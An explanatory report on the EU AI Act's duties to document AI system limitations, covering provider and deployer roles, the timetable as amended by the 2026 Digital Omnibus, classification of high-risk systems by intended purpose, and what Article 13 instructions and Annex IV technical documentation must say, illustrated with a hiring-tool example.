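# Transparency and documentation of AI system limitations under the EU AI Act and related regulation

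## The AI Act's roles, risk classes and timetable

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds directly in every member state. It takes effect in stages, the last main one in August 2028. Among other things, it requires companies to document what certain AI systems can and cannot do, to design those systems so that a person can intervene, and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

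The company that builds an AI system usually knows more about its limitations than the people who buy it, and far more than the people it is used to assess. A limitation is a known or foreseeable condition in which the system performs worse, fails or creates a risk. For example, software that ranks job applications might work well on CVs written in German but badly on CVs translated from Arabic. The employer cannot tell this from the ranking, which the applicant does not see.

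The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept the core duties but changed the start dates of those that matter most for documentation.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells a supermarket chain a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A woman applies to manage one of the chain's shops, and the tool ranks her 212th.

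The software company is the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. The Lyon company would still be the provider if it had hired contractors to build the tool and put its own brand on the result.

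The supermarket chain is the deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The recruiter who opens the ranking is normally on the deployer's staff and has no separate legal role. If the chain's IT department had built the tool for in-house use, the chain would be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

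The applicant is an affected person, meaning that others use the system's output about her. Article 2 brings affected persons in the Union within the law's scope, yet Article 3, which now defines seventy terms, has no entry for them. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that they are not among the law's "actors", the parties that carry duties. Affected persons have a few rights, chiefly to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to obtain an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86).

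*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six main categories of actor. The remaining ones mostly concern supply chains. If the ranking tool came from a company in California, the European firm that first placed it on the EU market under that company's name would be an importer, and a reseller further along would be a distributor. The Californian company would still be a provider, since the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers bear most of the obligations, including the extensive documentation.

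Another company often supplies the language model behind such a tool. If the Lyon firm licensed its model from a large AI developer, that developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The Lyon firm, which builds the model into its own system, is a "downstream provider".

### The classes of rule

The Act has four classes of rule, and a product can come under several of them or almost none.

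Article 5 bans some AI practices, and documenting them candidly does not make them lawful. For example, it forbids scraping facial images in bulk to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. For providers, the new bans cover systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards where such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

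High-risk systems are lawful but carry the heaviest duties, among them nearly all the detailed rules on describing limitations. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

- **By its use.** Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. The hiring tool is here.
- **By the product it belongs to.** Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third party to assess the product.

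Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Under the amended text, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider who relies on this exception must record its reasoning before the system goes on sale. The exception never covers systems that profile people, such as tools that score applicants from their personal data. The Digital Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, which covers products that the Act regulates mainly through each sector's own legislation.

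Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that talk to people, generate synthetic content, recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. These duties require a notice or label and can apply in addition to the high-risk rules. If the Lyon company adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, the product is a high-risk system, and it must also be clear to applicants that they are talking to a machine.

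Chapter V covers general-purpose models separately because nobody can classify them by use in advance. The same language model may write poems in one product and rank job applicants in another. Providers must therefore document the model itself, and providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale harms.

A spam filter would ordinarily fall into none of these classes. Its provider and business users then have only the duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems. They must take measures to support "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way. Until July 2026, companies had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they need only support its development, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

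### A product-safety law

The Act's method comes from EU product law. RTR names the rules on general product safety and on medical devices as models. Under this approach, the maker works out what the law requires, designs and tests the product accordingly, compiles a file of evidence, signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the CE mark. The state does not usually inspect each product before sale, but its market surveillance authorities can check products afterwards and order corrections or a withdrawal.

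For high-risk AI, the file of evidence is called the technical documentation, and the process of showing that a system meets the requirements is called the "conformity assessment". An outside organisation, known as a notified body, sometimes has to take part. But among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require one, according to recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus on AI. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law.) The Lyon company will therefore assess its own hiring tool, and no outsider has to read its account of the tool's limitations before the supermarket chain starts ranking people with it.

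This arrangement relies heavily on what the provider chooses to write. It is familiar from lifts and toys, where defects tend to become apparent sooner or later. But a ranking that is worse for some applicants than for others may never be noticed unless someone tests for it and records the result.

### Four audiences for information

The Act has no single disclosure document. It sends different information to four kinds of reader, under different articles.

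Authorities receive the most information under the AI Act. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex IV. The documentation must be clear and complete enough for authorities and notified bodies to judge whether the system complies. Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI set the equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

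Deployers get instructions for use under Article 13. The Lyon company would have to use these instructions to tell the supermarket chain what the tool is for and where it performs badly.

Article 53(1)(b) benefits companies that build on a general-purpose model. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, describes the corresponding list, Annex XII, as documentation that model providers give to the downstream providers that integrate the model.

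Article 50 requires notices and labels informing the public that AI is in use or that content is artificial, but these need not state how often the system is wrong.

In the hiring case, knowledge of a limitation has to pass from the model developer to the Lyon company and then to the supermarket chain, which decides what to do about the applicant ranked 212th. Each company can pass on only what the previous one told it or what it found out itself. Article 13 does not address the applicant, and the explanation she may request under Article 86 concerns the decision about her, not the tool's general weaknesses.

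### The timetable

The table follows Articles 111 and 113 of the Act as the Digital Omnibus amended them. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the full amended text of that article, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same main dates.

| Date | What starts | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with almost no duties yet | Article 113 |
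| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions | Chapters I and II |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties | Chapters V, VII and XII (except Article 101); Chapter III, Section 4; Article 78 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force, with the softer literacy duty; changes to other EU laws apply | Articles 4 and 102 to 110 |
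| 2 August 2026 | General start date: notices and labels for the public; fines for providers of general-purpose models | Articles 50 and 101, and everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Articles 5(1)(ba) and (bb), 111(4) |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply | Article 111(3) |
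| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Article 111(2) |

Summaries of these dates sometimes disagree, especially on the marking of AI-generated content. The amendment gave four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with Article 50(2), the marking rule, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. An image generator launched that September therefore had to mark its output from its first day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* states more broadly that the amendment postponed Article 50(2) to 2 December. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS,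 supports the narrower reading and adds that the other duties in Article 50 were not deferred.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed, and why

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Section 1 defines which systems count as high-risk. Section 2 sets the requirements for them, including technical documentation, instructions for use and human oversight. Section 3 assigns duties to providers, deployers and others. These sections contain almost all of the Act's requirements to document the limits of high-risk systems. They were postponed by sixteen months for Annex III systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for Annex I systems, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Only Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, was exempt from the postponement.

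The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk rules would have started.

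Recitals 2 and 40 of the Digital Omnibus on AI give the official reasons for changing the date. Recital 2 attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in the technical standards that would show providers how to comply and in the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment. Recital 40 repeats this point for high-risk systems in particular and adds missing guidance as a further cause. It concludes that keeping the old date would have jeopardised the rules' effective start and risked a significant rise in costs.

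The evidence on authorities supports this. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate them, but when the Future of Privacy Forum checked after the Omnibus appeared, the Commission's list showed that only five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had given final notification of their central contact point. Three more were awaiting final national decisions. The argument from standards is somewhat weaker, because standards are voluntary and a provider can describe a system's known failures without one. Their absence makes compliance more expensive and less certain, which is roughly the argument in the recitals. Neither recital discusses how the wait might harm job applicants and others in their position, and the delay remains in dispute.

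The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and Council chose fixed dates in the final law. If the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

### What binds on 6 December 2026

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause, and the list of live duties supports the warning. On 6 December 2026 the following apply:

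- all the prohibitions in Article 5, including the two that are four days old;
- the literacy duty in Article 4;
- the documentation and other duties of general-purpose model providers, except for models from before August 2025, which have until August 2027;
- all of Article 50, now including the marking of output by older generative systems.

The duties of high-risk providers and deployers do not yet apply. If the language model underneath the hiring tool came out after 2 August 2025, its developer must already give the Lyon company information about what the model can and cannot do. But the AI Act does not yet require the Lyon company to give the supermarket chain similar information, or the chain to put a competent person in charge of checking the rankings. The chain must support its recruiters' AI literacy. If a chatbot conducts the interviews, applicants must be able to tell that it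 is a chatbot. Other laws, especially on data protection, apply regardless.

A few provisions do not fit neatly into either group. One is the right to an explanation in Article 86, which lies outside the postponed sections and so has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market also suggests that the right covers few decisions before then. The amended text does not expressly resolve the question, so an applicant who relies on Article 86 today can expect a dispute over whether it applies.

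## How the stated purpose of a system decides which rules apply

Whether the high-risk rules apply to a product depends mainly on what its provider says it is for. If one company sold software to recruiters for ranking job applicants, and another sold nearly identical software to shops for ranking customer complaints, only the first would be selling a high-risk system. Whether a company has to document its system's limitations under the high-risk rules can therefore depend on the wording of a sentence in a manual or on a sales page.

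The AI Act calls a system's stated purpose its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the information the provider supplies. That information includes the instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, other statements, and the technical documentation, but not plans the developers never disclosed.

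The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose. The provider of the complaints software has therefore not sold a high-risk system just because a few recruiters start ranking applicants with it.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official account of this test. It was published on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines will still shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027 onwards, according to the newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines* from EU AI Regulation Decoded.

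The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year but does not appear to have done so yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main developments up to 24 November, including a new draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, but no final classification guidelines are among them. The May draft is therefore still the version to use, though its details could change.

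### Matching the purpose to the annexes

The provider must classify the system before placing it on the market. For products, the provider applies the third-party assessment test of Annex I. Article 6(3) allows no exceptions to this test.

Annex III of the EU AI Act names eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and lists particular uses within each. The list is exhaustive, so software for a personnel department is not high-risk merely because employment is one of the areas. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include systems that appreciably influence who gets the job, for instance by drawing up a shortlist, even if they do not determine the outcome. Point 4(a) does not cover software that only flags discriminatory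 wording in job advertisements. It also does not cover a tool that helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy, because the applicant controls it rather than the employer.

A system can match Annex III even if a person makes the final decision, a point vendors often stress. According to the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on the match because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so promising it should not take a system out of that class. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels some of them "high risk". An employer with many applications may reject those people before anyone opens their files, even though human review is formally part of the process.

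A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission would assess them as one system. For example, a module that extracts work histories from CVs might be exempt on its own, but not if it feeds a module that ranks the applicants. The draft applies the same principle to AI agents that work through a series of linked actions.

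### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system that matches Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft.

- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as checking applicants' bar membership numbers against an official register.
- **It improves the result of work that a person has already completed**, such as polishing the style of a judgment without changing its content.
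- **It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions**, such as signs of bias in anonymised hiring records, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessments unless a person properly reviews them.
- **It performs a preparatory task**, such as giving a benefits official the legal provisions that may be relevant to a case.

The provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless, but the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the conditions for the exceptions narrowly, asking whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers expect.

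Small differences in function can decide the matter. Suppose a recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications for a job and an AI system turns them into a job description. The Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, the exception no longer applies, since those choices affect who can get the job. Similarly, a system may organise the information in CVs into a searchable database, but it may not score the applicants. (The draft calls the database a narrow procedural task and then cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, which the final version will presumably correct.)

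A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exceptions. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. In hiring, the person profiled need not be the applicant. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses AI to find inconsistencies in its hiring decisions. This use might have qualified for an exception, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, so it remains high-risk.

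A provider that successfully claims an exception owes none of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, and neither do its customers. They have no right under the Act to instructions that describe the system's limitations. The provider has two duties instead:

1. It must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. The Commission expects this to state the intended purpose, why the system matches Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone.
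2. It must register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus simplified this step in order to reduce costs, according to recital 22 of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

No item in the assessment covers how often the system is wrong. The provider must give the assessment to a market surveillance authority on request, but the draft does not call for sending it to customers. The draft only encourages customers to check the database before they buy. Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around those rules.

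### A chatbot whose terms forbid CV screening

General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their providers often advertise them for almost any use. Paragraph 12 of the draft covers providers that present a system as broadly applicable without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission will treat the intended purpose of such a system as including high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A prohibition in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the prohibited use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials.

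A company might sell businesses a general chatbot under terms of service that forbid using it to screen CVs, yet publish a video on its website in which a recruiter uploads forty CVs and asks the chatbot for the best five.

The terms and the video both count as evidence of the intended purpose, but they contradict each other. Under paragraph 12 the video prevails, so the intended purpose includes CV screening, which falls under point 4(a) of Annex III. None of the exceptions applies. Picking the best five CVs is an evaluation, which is neither a narrow procedural task nor a preparatory one, and evaluating people from their CVs is profiling. The system would still be high-risk even though the recruiter in the video reads all five CVs before inviting anyone. From 2 December 2027, the company would have to meet all the duties of providers of high-risk systems, including supplying instructions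 for use that describe where the chatbot performs badly.

Changes to the company's materials would change the result:

| What the company publishes | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| The terms forbid CV screening, but a video promotes it | High-risk |
| The company advertises the chatbot for any task and excludes nothing | High-risk |
| The terms forbid all Annex III uses; the general advertising does not mention them | Uncertain |
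| The terms, manual and sales pages all exclude the uses in Annex III, and nothing promotes them | Not high-risk |

The third row is uncertain because the exclusion is real but appears in only one document. The draft says that limits should be coherent "across all materials", but does not explain whether each document must repeat them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) says that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not work. The law firm advises providers to draft their promotional materials as carefully as their contracts, and to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system.

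### How a deployer becomes a provider

Suppose the company removes the video and excludes hiring in all its materials. A supermarket chain then buys the chatbot for writing emails, and the chain's IT department sets it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25(1), the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the purpose of a system that was not high-risk before. (A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or by substantially modifying one.)

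The chain must now produce the technical documentation for a system it did not build. It can test how the chatbot ranks the chain's past applicants, but it may know little about how the system works or what data went into it. The chatbot company, as the original provider, would ordinarily have to help. Under Article 25(2), however, it need not hand over documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the company out of the high-risk class can therefore also leave the chain without the information it needs.

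It is less clear how much use it takes to change a system's purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that users may take on a provider's obligations if their use qualifies as high-risk. A company that builds a ranking tool on top of a chatbot has plainly changed the chatbot's purpose, but it is much more doubtful whether a recruiter does so by pasting three CVs into it once, against company policy. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

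### The dispute over paragraph 12

As the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups argue the draft guidelines put far too many systems in the high-risk class. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, welcomed the risk-based approach but asked for more legal certainty, particularly about intended purpose.

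BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, went further in comments dated 7 September, arguing that the draft abandons the Act's risk-based approach. It reads the draft as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider prevents every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA argues that no provider can do that, because such a system can by nature serve many purposes. In its view, classification would then depend on what the system can do rather than what the provider intends, and nearly every general-purpose system would count as high-risk.

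abeldantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, calls this a straw man. Paragraph 12 does not make a system high-risk merely because it can rank CVs. The provider must also have presented it as suitable for everything and failed to exclude the high-risk uses in earnest. Without such a rule, a disclaimer would be an easy way out of the law: a company could advertise its chatbot to recruiters and avoid every high-risk duty with one line in its terms.

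I think the defenders are mostly right about the wording.

The draft asks providers to limit or exclude uses in their published materials, which is much less demanding than requiring them to make those uses technically impossible. Since Annex III is a finite list, a provider can name every use it wants to exclude. The rule against contradictory marketing is also well supported, because Article 3(12) counts promotional materials as evidence of the intended purpose.

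BSA has a stronger case on the draft's discussion of elections, where the European Commission says that general-purpose systems are not high-risk if they have sufficient safeguards, and gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice. That concerns how the system behaves as well as how the provider describes it, and a company could reasonably wonder whether its chatbot must also refuse to rank CVs. Article 25(1) also mentions general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist.

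Paragraph 12 is weakest on providers that exclude no uses. A company that advertises a chatbot "for any task" has arguably included hiring, but the definition refers to a "specific context", and a court might find that the company never specified one. Until that is settled, the easiest precaution is for providers to exclude every use in Annex III in every document. Customers would then know which uses the provider forbids, but not how badly the chatbot performs at them.

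## What high-risk documentation must say about limits

The provider of a high-risk system must describe the system's limitations in both the instructions for use (Article 13) and the much larger technical documentation (Article 11). Neither duty applies before December 2027.

Some older systems may never need either document. Under Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A supermarket chain that buys a ranking tool in 2029 might receive no Article 13 instructions because the tool first went on sale in November 2027.

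### A system that deployers can understand

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The requirements for the manual come after this. Suppose the Lyon company's hiring tool scores each applicant out of 100. A recruiter who sees scores of 70 and 72 needs some way to tell whether the difference is meaningful, and the company may have to change what appears on the screen to make that clear.

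The Act requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency, judged by whether the provider and the deployer can meet their obligations. The supermarket chain's obligations include following the instructions, monitoring the tool and having people oversee it.

It is less clear whether recruiters must be able to find out why the tool ranked a particular applicant 212th. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, distinguishes a broad sense of interpretability, understanding how a system works in general and where it tends to fail, from a narrow sense, understanding why it produced a particular output. A provider can make individual outputs understandable by using a simple model, such as a decision tree whose rules a person can read, or software that generates explanations for a complex model afterwards. Schnurr, a professor of information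 systems, argues that information about capabilities and limitations will generally be enough, and that only some uses call for more. He points out that simple models often predict less accurately and that explanation software has its own limitations.

The wording of Article 13 mostly supports him. Under paragraph 3, providers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which would make little sense if every system had to have that ability. But paragraph 1 refers to interpreting "a system's output", and a recruiter who has only a number and a general manual may not be able to do that.

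### How the instructions must read

Under Article 13(2), the instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information that is "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, providers should consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of their target deployers, and write in a language those deployers can easily understand, as determined by the member state. Instructions that gave a personnel department only an "F1 score", a statistic that combines two kinds of error, would probably fall short even if the figure was correct.

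Recital 72 also recommends including examples "where appropriate", for instance of a system's limitations and its intended and precluded uses. The Lyon company might show a CV its tool handles badly next to one it handles well. A recital can guide how an article is interpreted but creates no duty, so instructions without examples could still comply.

The Act does not prescribe a layout. Schnurr suggests starting from the model card, a short summary of an AI model's uses and test results that many developers already publish. Since a model card describes only the model, he would add information on how the system processes data before and after the model runs. In a hiring tool, the software that extracts text from a CV could cause as many errors as the model that ranks it.

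### What the instructions must contain

Article 13(3) sets the minimum contents. Point (a) requires the provider's name and contact details. Point (b), which has seven parts, requires most of the information about limitations that a deployer will receive.

The first part is the intended purpose. A tool meant to rank shop managers may do that well but be useless for ranking lorry drivers.

Part (ii) covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each, the provider must state the level it has tested and that deployers can expect, and for accuracy it must also give the metrics. Robustness means how well a system handles errors and inconsistencies, such as a CV with the dates in the wrong order. The provider must also name any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect those levels. Article 15(3), in the original text reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), separately requires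 the provider to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions. The Digital Omnibus did not amend that paragraph.

Neither provision sets a minimum level of accuracy. Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level. Schnurr proposes that a system should normally be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as the conventional software commonly used for it if that software is more accurate. The Act contains no such rule, so a provider could declare a low figure and argue that it is appropriate.

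The choice of metric matters as much as the figure. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90% accurate, because it would classify the 900 unsuitable applicants correctly. The supermarket chain would learn more from the share of suitable applicants that the tool shortlists, which would be zero.

Part (iii) requires the provider to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when deployers use the system as intended and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the Lyon company foresees that busy recruiters will reject everyone in the bottom half of the ranking without opening a file, it must warn about this even if its terms forbid the practice.

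The remaining parts of point (b) all come with a qualification:

- (iv) "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output;
- (v) "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used;
- (vi) "when appropriate", specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the data used for training, validation and testing;
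- (vii) "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

Under part (vi), the provider could tell the chain that the tool accepts CVs only as text files, or that the test data came entirely from French companies. Under part (vii), it could explain that a difference of two points is too small to matter.

Points (c) to (f) deal with the system over time. Under point (c), the provider must describe any changes to the system and its performance that it planned at the time of the initial conformity assessment, such as retraining the model every three months. Planning changes has a legal advantage for the provider, because a planned change does not normally count as a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee. Deployers still need to know about planned changes, since the tool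 they use in June may rank people differently from the one they bought in January.

Point (d) requires a description of the human oversight measures in Article 14, including any technical features that help deployers interpret the output. Point (e) covers the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance, including how often it needs updates. A hiring tool's expected lifetime is a kind of limitation, because job titles and qualifications change. Point (f) requires, where relevant, a description of how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, which automatically record events during use. Logs can help reveal problems that the provider did not foresee.

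### What the technical documentation adds

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date.

*Annex IV* of the AI Act lists nine points that the technical documentation must cover, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". The documentation includes the instructions for use, so someone who has all of it can compare what the provider told its customers with what the provider knew.

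Point 3 of the annex, the central passage on limitations, requires detailed information on the system's capabilities and limitations in performance, including its overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The documentation must also cover "foreseeable unintended outcomes" and the sources of any risk of discrimination or of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. An unintended outcome might be that the tool ranks parents lower because it penalises gaps in employment.

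The file must also show how the provider reached its conclusions. Under point 2, it must describe the key design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs the provider made to comply. It must also contain the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Under point 4, the provider must explain why the performance metrics suit the system. If the Lyon company had chosen the 90% figure for a tool that rejects everyone, it would have to justify that choice here.

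### One limitation, from the test to the documents

Suppose the Lyon company wants to know how its tool handles CVs translated from Arabic. Article 9, the Act's rule on risk management, requires testing before the system goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. The company picks the share of suitable applicants who reach the shortlist as its metric and sets a threshold of at least 80% for every language group.

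It then tests the tool on 200 people whom a panel of recruiters has judged suitable. Of these, 180 wrote their CVs in French and 20 had them translated from Arabic. The tool shortlists 162 people in the French group and 12 in the Arabic group:

- French: 162 ÷ 180 = 90%
- Arabic: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%
- everyone: 174 ÷ 200 = 87%

The overall figure meets the threshold, but the Arabic group's result does not. Because that group had only 20 people, its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39% and 78% (a 95% confidence interval). Even the top of that range is below the threshold.

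The result now enters the risk management process, which VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as continuous throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify and assess foreseeable risks, reduce them, and update its measures as it learns from use. Under Article 9(5), as AGORA reproduces it, the provider should eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information required by Article 13, with training where appropriate. The provider therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual when it could feasibly fix the problem.

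The company retrains the model on more translated CVs, and in a larger test the rate rises to 72%, which is still too low. The company therefore makes the tool mark every translated CV so that a recruiter reads it whatever its rank. It records the remaining weakness in both documents, but in different forms.

| | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Result for translated CVs | Accuracy for the group | The circumstance that lowers accuracy; the group's figure "when appropriate" |
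| Evidence | Test logs and signed reports, including the first test | The metric and the tested level of accuracy; information on the test data "when appropriate" |
| Choice of metric | The metric and why it suits the tool | The metric |
| Risk to applicants | A detailed description of the risk management system and the sources of discrimination | The circumstances that may lead to a risk to fundamental rights |
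| Response | An assessment of which oversight measures the tool needs, and any trade-offs in design | The measures, such as reading every marked CV |

The first row matters most to the supermarket chain. The company must mention translated CVs in the instructions, because it knows that they lower the tool's accuracy and part (ii) is not qualified by "when appropriate". But part (ii) expressly requires only the circumstance, not the size of the effect. The company could therefore state that accuracy may be lower for translated CVs, alongside an overall figure of 87%, and leave the chain to guess whether the gap is two points or eighteen. Part (v) would require the accuracy figure for applicants with translated CVs if the company, or later an authority, considers it appropriate to disclose. An authority could also argue that instructions without that figure are not "complete".

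### Why deployers do not see the tests

Article 13 gives deployers no right to see the test reports. Schnurr sees good reasons for this. The two documents have different readers and purposes, and a selection of aggregated information is easier to understand than a full file. Aggregation can also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, for instance about the model or the test data. He adds that the information must remain detailed enough for deployers to draw meaningful conclusions from it. (His paper comes from a project of the think tank CERRE that had support or input from companies including Amazon and Microsoft, and also from two telecoms regulators.)

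Trade secrets may justify withholding the model's design or the test CVs, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold the number of people in each group or the range of uncertainty around a result. In the hiring example, a chain that sees the 60% figure should also know that it is based on twenty people, and disclosing that would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

Article 13(3) sets only a minimum, so a deployer can ask for more than the Act guarantees. A large supermarket chain might make the test reports a condition of the contract, or run the tool on its own past applicants. A shop with twelve employees probably has neither the bargaining power nor enough past applicants for a useful test, so it will have to take the instructions on trust.

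Deployers may also be the first to notice a failure. Schnurr recommends that providers collect reports of failures, update the instructions accordingly and make the new version accessible to all deployers. Article 11 requires an up-to-date file, which includes the instructions, but Article 13 does not expressly require providers to send revised instructions to customers who have already bought the system.

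### Words that leave the choice to the provider

"Foreseeable" is the most important of the flexible words, because without it a provider could avoid disclosing a limitation by never testing for it. The Act does not define the word on its own. If it means what a competent provider would have foreseen, the Lyon company could not justify leaving translated CVs out of its documentation by saying it had tested only French ones. If it means only what the company itself foresaw, it adds little to "known". The first reading fits a product-safety law much better, but an authority would still have to show, after the event, that the company should have thought of the problem.

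Part (ii) refers to "known *and* foreseeable" circumstances that affect accuracy, while part (iii) refers to any "known *or* foreseeable" circumstance that may lead to a risk. Read literally, part (ii) would not cover a circumstance that was foreseeable but unknown to the provider. The difference is probably accidental, and a court would have reason to read both phrases the same way, but a provider could argue for the literal reading.

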